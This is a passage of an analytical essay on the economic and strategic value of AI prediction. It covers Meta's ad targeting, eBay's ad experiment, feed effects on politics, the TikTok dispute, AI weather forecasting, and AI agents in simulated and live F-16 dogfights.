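Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what advertisers would lose if Meta's software no longer learned from purchases on other companies' sites. According to the slides for an earlier version, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), the researchers took live campaigns that used this data to find likely buyers. For a small share of the traffic, they had the system look for people likely to click instead, since Meta can observe clicks itself. Under both targeting methods, they withheld the ad from a random group of people and compared that group's purchases with everyone else's to estimate how many customers the ad brought in.

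The median cost of an extra customer was $38.16 with the purchase data and $49.93, or 31% more, without it. Losing the data hurt small advertisers most. Ads that used the data also brought in more long-term customers per dollar.

The study covered almost all advertisers who used this kind of targeting. The researchers wrote to them beforehand and 94% did not opt out, which left 70,909 experiments in 161 countries. One of the four researchers works at Meta, which has an interest in showing that the data is valuable, but the random assignment makes the result much stronger evidence than anything in an earnings call. Wernerfelt and colleagues warn that they measured only the immediate loss. If every advertiser lost the data at once, ad prices might fall, and Meta might find other ways to predict purchases. They also don't claim to know whether society gains, because they didn't measure what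 privacy is worth to the people whose purchases Meta tracks.

In 2021, Apple's iPhones began asking users whether an app could track them in other companies' apps and websites, and many refused. Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year, around 8% of its 2021 revenue. Its revenue fell by 1% in 2022, its first annual decline as a public company, though a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok also contributed. Meta still had its users, but Apple's change had made its predictions about them worse. Revenue grew again in 2023, after Meta had rebuilt its models to rely less on the missing data.

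### When eBay stopped buying search ads

Advertisers can pay for ads that do almost nothing. In 2012 the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who were working with eBay, tested its search ads, which cost the company tens of millions of dollars a year. They published the results in *Econometrica* in 2015.

eBay first stopped paying for ads that appeared when someone searched for its name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back at once through the free search result. eBay then switched off its other Google ads in about 30% of American regional markets for 60 days. Sales there were less than 1% lower than elsewhere, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Simple comparisons of spending and sales had suggested a return of more than 4,000%, but the experiment's estimate was −63%, a loss of about 63 cents on every dollar spent.

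Google's researchers had reported a very different result in 2011. Across more than 400 cases in which advertisers paused their search ads, free results failed to replace 89% of the lost clicks. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Google counted clicks across many kinds of advertiser, while eBay is a famous site that people find without help. But anyone who applied Google's average to eBay would have been badly wrong.

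eBay's ads did attract people who were new to the site or rarely used it. Most of the money went on regular customers, who clicked on an ad because it was the nearest link. This fits what Wernerfelt and colleagues found, because small businesses are mostly unknown to the people who see their ads and so have more to gain from them.

The eBay test makes revenue a less reliable measure of skill, since Google was paid whether or not its ads worked. Most advertisers also can't check whether their ads work. When Randall Lewis and Justin Rao studied 25 large advertising experiments, the typical estimate of the return on spending had a margin of error too wide to distinguish a very profitable campaign from a losing one. The companies that sell the ads usually also measure the results, which gives them some power over what their customers believe about those results.

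### Can a feed change people's politics?

Researchers usually need a platform's permission to change its feed, and Meta gave it for the 2020 US election. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, they showed some of these users the newest posts first instead of those Meta's software ranked highest. This group saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party did not detectably change. Two related experiments, which removed reshared posts or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, did not change opinions either.

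Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had adjusted its ranking around the election to suppress misinformation. The experiment may therefore have compared the newest-first feed with a ranked feed that filtered out more misinformation than usual.

Two later experiments on X found effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran the first, published in *Science* in 2025, without asking X for permission. Their 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic actions, then moved those posts up or down the feed. For the second, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one.

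| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed replaced with newest first | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved up or down | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party |
| X, 2023 | Chronological users given the ranked feed | 7 weeks | Shift to the right of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points on some questions |
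| X, 2023 | Ranked-feed users given the chronological one | 7 weeks | None comparable |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the two-point shift they found with about three years of ordinary change in American polarization. The shift appeared among supporters of both parties, but the ten-day study was too short to show whether it lasts.

The *Nature* study may explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in political attitudes. X's ranked feed showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts and kept following them after the researchers turned the ranking off. Meta's users had spent years with a ranked feed before 2020, so three months without it might not have undone its effects either. The 2023 shift appeared in views on particular subjects, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but not in party loyalty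 or hostility to the other side. The study covered one platform in one year, so it can't establish what feeds do in general, and it doesn't show that anyone at X intended the shift.

Owners can deliberately change which posts their platforms promote. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, was angry that a post by President Biden had drawn more views than his own. According to the report, engineers then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, a change that required control of the formula but no skill at prediction.

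### China and the United States fight over TikTok

TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, and its main feed consists largely of videos from strangers that its recommender predicts the viewer will like. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later China began requiring a government licence to export personalised recommendation technology, which let Beijing block any sale that included the recommender.

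Congress tried again in April 2024 with a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 2025, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop it. The law also barred the new owner from working with ByteDance to run the recommendation algorithm. Lawmakers feared that China could collect data on 170 million American users and use the feed to influence them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 based only on the concern about data collection. The government had acknowledged in a lower court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

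TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day, and Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a new American joint venture took over. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance owns 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. The venture is responsible for retraining the recommender on American users' data, which Oracle stores. ByteDance therefore gave up much of its say over what Americans see, but it kept the American advertising and online shopping businesses, which bring in the money. Some members of Congress questioned whether licensing ByteDance's algorithm to the venture was the kind of cooperation that the law forbids.

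Governments have not fought over any of the other narrow systems in this way. The dispute is good evidence that both states consider a popular feed valuable. It is weaker evidence of what the feed can do, because officials can overestimate its effects and China may partly have wanted something to bargain with in a trade conflict.

TikTok also tried to use its audience to stop the law. In March 2024 it showed American users a message urging them to call their representatives. Calls flooded congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to none. Some members took the calls as proof of the danger the bill was meant to address. India had already shown how quickly a state can end a platform's influence when it banned TikTok in June 2020 and ByteDance lost about 200 million users.

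### Was it the predictions or the audience?

Meta may be powerful simply because billions of people already use its apps, in which case any competent software would give it the same power. An experiment on Facebook during the 2010 congressional elections supports this. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2012 that one message encouraging people to vote, shown to about 60 million users, brought out some 340,000 extra voters. Nearly everyone saw the same message, so it relied on Facebook's large audience and required no predictions about individual users.

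The 2020 feed experiment gives a rough way to separate the two. Its participants were heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those who saw the newest posts first spent 37% more, so losing the ranking cut their time by about a fifth. On Instagram the cut was about 11%, and people spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. Wernerfelt and colleagues found an effect of similar size. Their 31% higher cost per customer means that each dollar brings in about 24% fewer customers, although Meta's software was still predicting clicks in their test.

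So even with much cruder predictions, Meta would keep most of its users' time and most of its value to advertisers for at least a few months. But these effects were measured on people whose friends still had the ranked feed, and whose apps had already been tuned for years to hold their attention. If Facebook alone went back to showing the newest posts first, the loss would probably grow as people moved to rivals.

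An audience alone doesn't earn much, either. More than two billion people use WhatsApp every day, and Meta kept it almost free of ads for years. Businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp, and by the end of 2025 this was bringing in just over $2 billion a year, about 1% of Meta's revenue. Meta also earns money from Facebook and Instagram ads that open a WhatsApp chat, though.

TikTok's rise is the best evidence that prediction matters. Facebook had about two billion users when TikTok reached the United States, and a newcomer could not have matched its network of friends. TikTok didn't need such a network because its software could learn people's tastes from how long they watched each video. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta holds an illegal monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube now compete with it for users' time. TikTok's developer,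 ByteDance, also bought part of the app's audience by acquiring the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and spending heavily on advertising, some of it on Facebook.

Instagram and YouTube soon added short-video feeds like ByteDance's, but a large platform's data is much harder to copy. X's ranking code has been public since 2023 without producing a serious rival, because the code is of little use without a record of what hundreds of millions of people clicked on. American courts have treated such records as a barrier to competition. In September 2025, the judge who had found Google's search business to be an illegal monopoly ordered Google to share some of its data on users' searches and clicks with competitors. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta now uses the data it receives from other businesses to help choose posts as well as ads.

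Better predictions of what people want to see keep them on the app longer, which produces more data to improve the predictions and attracts more advertisers to bid against one another. TikTok broke into this cycle as a newcomer with better predictions, but it also took a great deal of money and an unusual format. No trading firm except perhaps Renaissance has held a lead as long as Google and Meta have held theirs in online advertising.

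This power belongs to the companies, and in some cases to one person. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through special shares. In January 2027 the company will create a new class of non-voting shares, which could let it issue more stock without weakening his control. He can also decide how Meta spends its advertising revenue. The company expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026 on data centres and other equipment, much of it for general AI.

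Courts and regulators have so far had more success getting money from Meta than changing how it operates. In August 2026 it agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $18.59 billion to settle claims that its apps harm teenagers' mental health. The payments run over ten years, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, so they would average about 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. Meta also agreed to limit how much children and teenagers use its apps. Those limits may hurt it more in the long run, because its recommender learns from the time people spend on the apps.

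## What are better weather forecasts worth, and who gets the value?

Meta profits from its predictions because it controls the apps where it uses them. A weather forecast is useful only if someone acts on it, for example by leaving the coast, planting later or buying gas, and most of the best forecasts are free. AI has made forecasts more accurate and much cheaper to produce. Economists have found that better forecasts can save many lives and a lot of money, but they have mostly studied forecasts made without the new AI models.

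### Forecasting without the equations

Weather services have traditionally forecast by solving physical equations. A program divides the atmosphere into boxes, estimates the current wind, temperature and humidity in each box from observations, and calculates how the air will move over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until the forecast extends to next week. With this method, better forecasts require better equations or bigger supercomputers, and a large archive of past weather doesn't directly help much.

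DeepMind's *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is a neural network that learned instead from such an archive, covering 39 years of weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe. To forecast ten days ahead, it runs 40 times, using its own predictions as input for later steps.

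GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, then the leading physics-based single forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. It made a forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, while HRES takes about an hour on a supercomputer. Training took four weeks on 32 chips, which would cost less than $100,000 at public cloud prices.

But GraphCast is trained to minimise average squared error, which favours bland forecasts. Suppose a town has an even chance of 40 km/h winds and 160 km/h winds. A prediction of 100 is always wrong by 60, for a squared error of 3,600. A prediction of 160 is right half the time and wrong by 120 the other half, for an average squared error of 7,200. The network therefore learns to predict 100, a wind speed that won't occur and wouldn't persuade anyone to evacuate.

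GenCast, a later DeepMind model, produces a range of possible forecasts. It refines random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, and different noise gives a different forecast. A forecaster can run it 50 times and count how many runs bring a storm to a town. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compares the model with the 50-run physics ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund. The model scored better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets for the weather of 2019, and each 15-day run took eight minutes on one chip. The main comparison leaves out rain because the researchers didn't trust the archived rainfall data, and the European Centre has since doubled its ensemble's resolution.

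The European Centre has built its own learned model, AIFS, described in *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). It has run AIFS as an official system alongside its physics model since 25 February 2025, and the AI forecasts come out earlier, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts AIFS's energy use at about a thousandth of a conventional system's. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a model it adapted from GraphCast.

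AI weather models still depend on physics-based models. They are trained on an archive made by fitting a physics model to old observations, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that public agencies make in much the same way.

### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using the new AI models in its forecasts in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared that season's forecasts with where each storm went. The table shows the average error in the Atlantic, converted from nautical miles.

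| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's model | 49 km | 77 km | 123 km | 321 km |
| NHC's official forecast | 58 km | 91 km | 151 km | 312 km |
| European Centre's physics model | 70 km | 121 km | 190 km | 323 km |
| US physics model | 85 km | 146 km | 238 km | 671 km |

Cangialosi and colleagues say DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" NHC's official forecast over the first three days, but their figures show that its three-day track error was 18% smaller. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track error was 22% smaller. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific. The samples are small, with only 59 Atlantic forecasts at five days.

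NHC's forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before issuing their own forecasts, and copying it would have made their Atlantic track predictions more accurate, on average, over the first three days. They couldn't have known this in advance, because the model had no record in live use.

DeepMind's lead on storm tracks seems to have grown in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), which uses figures from former NHC branch chief James Franklin, reports that by 6 September DeepMind's model had beaten every other public model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track error was up to 30% smaller than NHC's. On wind speed it was again about level with NHC, and a program that combines several models and corrects their biases did best.

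Most of that evidence probably comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026 and only one hurricane, the fewest since 1925, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). In August, forecasters at Colorado State University, who predict whole seasons rather than single storms, estimated that the season's total storm energy would be 41% of the average, but it was 16%.

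Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that the model gives forecasters an extra day, because its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The tests used storms from 2023 and 2024. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez are co-authors of the *Nature* paper behind the claim, Alet, Andersson and colleagues' *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), so some of the people who grade the model have also worked with its developers. This overlap matters less than it did for AlphaChip, because NHC's forecasts and storm tracks are public and anyone can check the calculations.

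Forecasters want steady predictions as well as accurate ones. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predictions jumped back and forth every few hours. The NHC forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island can use a steady forecast more easily.

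A more serious weakness of AIFS has been hurricane strength, which it predicted less accurately in 2025 than a simple estimate from past storms would have. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix, which Local 10 says cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The fix does not yet cover the ensemble that forecasters rely on most.

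The best-known success is Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest category. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that DeepMind's model made forecasters unusually confident, about three days ahead, that the storm would strengthen rapidly. NOAA slides show that the National Hurricane Center's predicted track was only 20 km off four days before landfall. Jamaicans had time to reach shelters, but their houses were still exposed, and the World Bank put the physical damage at about $8.8 billion, roughly 41% of the country's yearly output.

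### When does a better forecast change a decision?

Meteorologists have used a simple rule for this since the 1950s. Let C be the cost of protecting against an event, L the loss that protection would prevent, and p the chance of the event. Protecting costs C whatever happens, and doing nothing costs p × L on average. It therefore pays to protect when

p > C / L

Three hypothetical fruit growers each lose $40,000 of blossom whenever a damaging frost comes and they haven't protected their trees. Over several springs they face 100 cold nights, eight of them with a damaging frost. An old forecast marks 40 nights as risky, including seven of the eight frost nights, so the chance of frost on a marked night is 17.5%. A better forecast marks only 25 nights but still includes seven of the frost nights, which raises that chance to 28%. On unmarked nights, the chance falls from 1.7% to 1.3%.

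| Protection | Cost per night | Protect if the chance exceeds | Total cost with old forecast | Total cost with better forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | $400 | 1% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Heaters | $2,000 | 5% | $120,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Helicopter | $12,000 | 30% | $320,000 | $320,000 | $0 |

The grower with heaters runs them only on marked nights, so the better forecast saves 15 nights of fuel. Sprinklers are so cheap to run that their owner uses them every night with either forecast. The grower who would have to hire a helicopter never does, because even a 28% chance of frost is too low to justify it. If the forecast improved again and caught the same seven frosts while marking only 20 nights, the chance on a marked night would be 35%, and hiring the helicopter would save that grower $40,000. A small gain in accuracy can therefore be worth nothing to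 someone if it doesn't change what they do.

Price and colleagues applied the rule to heatwaves that occur about once in seven years, assuming that preparing costs a twentieth of the harm it prevents. They scored forecasts from 0 (knowing only the long-run average) to 1 (perfect foresight). For forecasts a day ahead, GenCast scored 1.9 times as high as the European ensemble. For the grower with heaters, the score would rise from 0.43 to 0.60. These scores measure what a user could gain by always following the rule, but some people can't afford to protect themselves, and others don't see or believe the forecast.

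### What people did with older forecasts

In *Fatal Errors*, a 2023 working paper, the economists Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine compared twelve years of deaths across the United States with errors in the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecasts. More people died when the weather turned out more extreme than forecast, but forecasts that were too extreme didn't save additional lives. More accurate forecasts would therefore save lives, because the deaths from one kind of error aren't offset by the other. The economists estimate that forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year, and that Americans would be willing to pay $112 billion for them over the rest of the century.

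In a 2024 working paper, Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik compared wind speed forecasts for US hurricanes since 2005 with protective spending before each storm and with damage and rebuilding costs afterwards. When forecasts were too low, people spent less on protection and damage rose. They estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 cut the total cost per hurricane by 19%, or about $5 billion on average. That is more than the US government spends on all weather forecasting in a year.

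Both studies cover years before weather services adopted the new AI models, so neither measures what those models have added. Molina and Rudik valued forecasts of local wind speed, which depends on a storm's strength as well as its track. So far, DeepMind's model has had a clear lead only on track. The first improvements in forecasts may also have been worth more than later ones. American forecasters issue hurricane warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive, so a better five-day forecast mainly helps people who need more time than that, such as those moving hospital patients.

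The best evidence on farmers comes from an experiment by Fiona Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. Farmers there rely on the monsoon, and seed sown before the rains properly begin can die. Before the 2022 season, the researchers gave farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. They offered farmers in another 50 villages insurance instead and left the other 100 as a comparison group. The forecasting method, developed in Potsdam, Germany, did not use the new AI models.

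Farmers who had expected an earlier monsoon than the forecast predicted cultivated about a fifth less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Those who had expected a later one spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that farmers will act on a forecast they trust. The study covered one state and one year, so it is weaker evidence of how much money forecasts make them over a run of good and bad seasons.

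### Text messages to 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. Researchers at the University of Chicago produced the forecasts. They had tested several AI models on predicting the start of the rains that farmers need for planting, because a model with a low average error can still predict that date badly. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes the method. The final system combined AIFS, Google's NeuralGCM (part physics, part neural network) and historical data.

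Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that sends advice to farmers by phone, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. Its work followed a 2024 pilot that sent forecasts of total seasonal rainfall to 8.6 million farmers in five states (*Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*). The 2025 programme covered 13 states. According to Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, the messages were meant to help farmers decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops or wait.

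The 2025 monsoon was a useful test because the rains started early and then stalled for weeks, so a farmer who sowed at the first rain could have lost the seed. The forecasts predicted the pause. But that is only one success, and the organisers don't seem to have published any measurement of the programme's effect on harvests or incomes. The Telangana experiment makes a benefit plausible but can't show its size, because it used a different forecast and the programme's text messages may persuade fewer people than visits.

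### Who keeps the value?

If the messages were worth only $1 to each farmer, the total would be $38 million, and neither Google nor the European Centre would receive any of it. They also earn nothing from the lives that better forecasts save. One household's use of a forecast doesn't reduce its value to others, and governments already provide forecasts free, so a company would struggle to charge the public for a slightly better one.

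DeepMind has also given away much of what it could have charged for. In August 2026 it released the code and trained parameters of its hurricane model, so any weather service can now run it. Google still benefits by using its forecasts in its own products, selling weather data through its cloud service and earning the goodwill of governments. It does not appear to have published how much money this brings in.

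Its model gives it little control over what people do in a storm, because NHC decides the official forecast and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation. NHC also has information the model lacks. NHC's operations chief, Dan Brown, points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that an algorithm does not look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

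### Traders and the weather

Energy traders are a partial exception, because they profit from knowing something before other people do. Cold weather raises demand for gas, so the price of gas futures (contracts for later delivery) moves when forecasts change. A standard American contract covers 10,000 million British thermal units. A trader who holds 1,000 contracts when a colder forecast raises the price by 10 cents per million units makes $1 million. Someone who buys at the new price a minute later makes nothing from that forecast, even if it is accurate.

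AI forecasts can help traders get ahead in this way. A firm with its own AI model can produce a forecast within minutes of receiving the latest estimate of current weather, while the physics models are still running. But weather agencies publish that estimate to everyone, and the European Centre now issues its own early AI forecasts. The head start has probably shrunk since 2025, and a firm that wants a lasting one needs private observations or a better model than the free ones.

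Trading firms value forecasts. Citadel, an American hedge fund firm, employs a team of weather scientists and reportedly made about $8 billion from commodities in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that year and European gas prices reached records, so a firm could have made large profits with ordinary forecasts. No trading firm seems to have published figures that separate the profits due to AI weather models from those due to capital, storage contracts or luck.

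The value of forecasts is clearer for wind farms, because grid operators pay more for electricity promised in advance. DeepMind reported in 2019 that it had trained a neural network to predict the output of 700 megawatts of Google's wind capacity 36 hours ahead, and that this raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20%. That figure is relative to making no promises at all, so a conventional forecast would have achieved part of the gain.

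The wind farm's gain also helps the grid, which doesn't have to burn as much fuel as a precaution. A gas trader's gain comes largely from whoever sold too cheaply. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that knowing something before others do can enrich a person while adding little or nothing to society's wealth. Early trading does some good, because a higher price encourages suppliers to bring in gas before the cold arrives. But a trader who learns of a cold spell an hour before everyone else may earn millions, even though an hour is rarely long enough to move much gas.

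## Do AI victories in simulated dogfights lead to military advantage?

In August 2020, an AI beat a human fighter pilot in five simulated dogfights in a row by acting before the pilot could. The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets that software will fly, but none seems to have fought in a war. The AI that has reached the battlefield, on small drones in Ukraine, has a much simpler skill than dogfighting.

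### Five fights to none

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, organised the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft within sight. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) says that the eight teams, which ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, had less than a year to train their programs.

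The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the simulator and supplied practice opponents. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory's best opponents learned by self-play. The newest version fought saved copies of earlier versions, mostly the stronger ones, and was added to the collection once it won often enough. As with board games, the rules were fixed and practice was quick.

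In the final, Heron Systems, a 30-person company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger". Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. They fought five times from neutral starting positions, and the agent won every time, usually as the aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived the first passes only in the last fight, and he never hit his opponent.

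Five fights against one pilot are a small sample, but the result doesn't depend on one unusually good program. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's agent, which came second, also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

### What the simulator made easy

The only weapon was the nose gun, and the simulator didn't model bullets. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2° wide extending from the agent's nose. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second at a distance of d feet:

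damage = (3000 − d) / 2500

An agent that holds its aim from 1,000 feet destroys an undamaged aircraft in 1.25 seconds, while one that holds it from 2,500 feet needs five seconds. At 1,000 feet, the cone in which it can do damage is only about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. Software that adjusts the controls many times a second is very good at keeping the aircraft's nose pointed that precisely.

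Each agent also received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, which "never happens in actual theater" (Aviation Today, 2020). The organisers tried to give Banger the same information through a virtual-reality headset, but he had to read a display while the agent received numbers. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered its own team, says that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

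Air Force training rules forbid F-16 pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may fire the gun. Heron's agent didn't have to follow these rules, but it did have to stay within the F-16's physical limits. It won largely by flying straight at its opponent and shooting, which pilots rarely do. Banger began by following the rules and then tried to adapt.

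This last advantage is less artificial than the others. Pilots avoid head-on passes because a collision would kill them both, but an air force might sensibly accept that risk for an uncrewed aircraft, especially one that cost less than the enemy's jet.

### The AI flies a real F-16

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the jet's first flights under AI control, in December 2022. Programs from four developers flew it, including one from Shield AI, which had bought Heron the year before. The opponents were simulated, and the programs behaved somewhat differently than they had in the simulator.

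In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in a dogfight against a piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres before letting the aircraft fly at each other nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet and at 1,200 miles per hour. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

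The agents now had to obey the same flying rules as human pilots, according to Prince's *The AI Test Force*. Shield AI (2025) says that in early test flights the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested limiting closing speed based on distance, and engineers added the limit to the training.

Officials refused to say whether the AI or the human pilot won the DARPA-sponsored dogfight, citing "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The best public clue comes from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024 through ten or a dozen set-ups with three versions of the AI. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024), he calls it "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. *An AI-powered fighter jet took the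 Air Force’s leader* (2024), an Associated Press report on the same flight in the Los Angeles Times, says some versions were already beating human pilots, but it gives no scores and names no source.

The only official description of a result in the air came from the programme's most senior supporter, who described a draw. The AI may have done worse than in 2020 because it had to follow the rules, the simulator was imperfect or the pilot had learned what to expect, but outsiders can't tell without the figures.

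Even in the live flights, the AI didn't have to find the enemy, which is the hardest part of air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the X-62A's agent didn't use sensors to track its opponent. The opposing aircraft sent its own position and movements to the agent in fewer than 100 numbers. A real fighter's sensors may produce megabits of data a second, including false alarms, and an enemy will jam them.

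### How often do pilots still dogfight?

John Stillion of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments compiled a database of more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965 for *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (2015). Guns accounted for about 65% of victories in 1965–69 but only about 5% in 1990–2002. Missiles accounted for the rest, and in the later period pilots fired roughly half of the winning shots from beyond visual range. By Stillion's account, a combat jet last shot down another with its gun in 1988. The AlphaDogfight Trials therefore tested gun combat, which had decided very few fights for thirty years.

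The later figures come from lopsided wars, though. Most of the winners were American or allied pilots guided by radar aircraft, and most of the losers were Iraqis and Serbs with much worse equipment. Two air forces with stealthy jets might detect each other only at short range, and commanders sometimes require pilots to identify a target by eye before firing. Dogfighting could matter more in a war between two such forces than Stillion's data suggest.

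In long-range combat, the first pilot to detect the other usually shoots first, and the one whose missile flies further can shoot and turn away. On 7 May 2025, India and Pakistan fought an air battle with more than a hundred aircraft, which mostly stayed on their own sides of the border. Reuters reported that August that, according to Pakistani officials, a Chinese-made missile had brought down an Indian Rafale from about 200 km away. It also reported that Indian pilots had thought they were out of range because they believed the missile reached only about 150 km. An accurate estimate of the missile's range might have helped the Rafale's pilot, but an AI that excelled at close-range turns would not have.

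Numbers matter too, and an old model of combat shows by how much. Suppose A aircraft fight B aircraft, all of them can shoot at any opponent, and each destroys enemies at a steady rate, a for one side and b for the other. Then each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of opponents still flying:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Lanchester's square law says that a·A² − b·B² stays constant during a battle, where A and B are the numbers of aircraft on each side and a and b are the rates at which each aircraft makes kills. The two sides are therefore evenly matched when a·A² = b·B². If 20 aircraft fight 10 equally good ones, the larger side has √(400 − 100), or about 17, left when the smaller has none. The ten would have to be four times as effective to draw. Software that doubled each aircraft's rate of kills would help as much as having 41% more aircraft, which is useful but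 less than "superhuman" might suggest.

Real battles depart from this model because aircraft hide, miss and run out of missiles. In the mid-2020s, the United States was making roughly 1,200 AIM-120s, its main long-range air-to-air missiles, each year. If 500 aircraft fired two each, they would use 1,000 in a single volley. In a long war, missile production could therefore limit an air force well before the quality of its software did.

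### A Swedish fighter at long range

Some developers have therefore moved to long-range combat. The Air Force Research Laboratory had already tested AI agents on the X-62A in December 2022, in long-range fights against a simulated adversary. In 2025 Helsing, a German defence company, went further with Centaur, an AI agent that flew Saab's Gripen E fighter.

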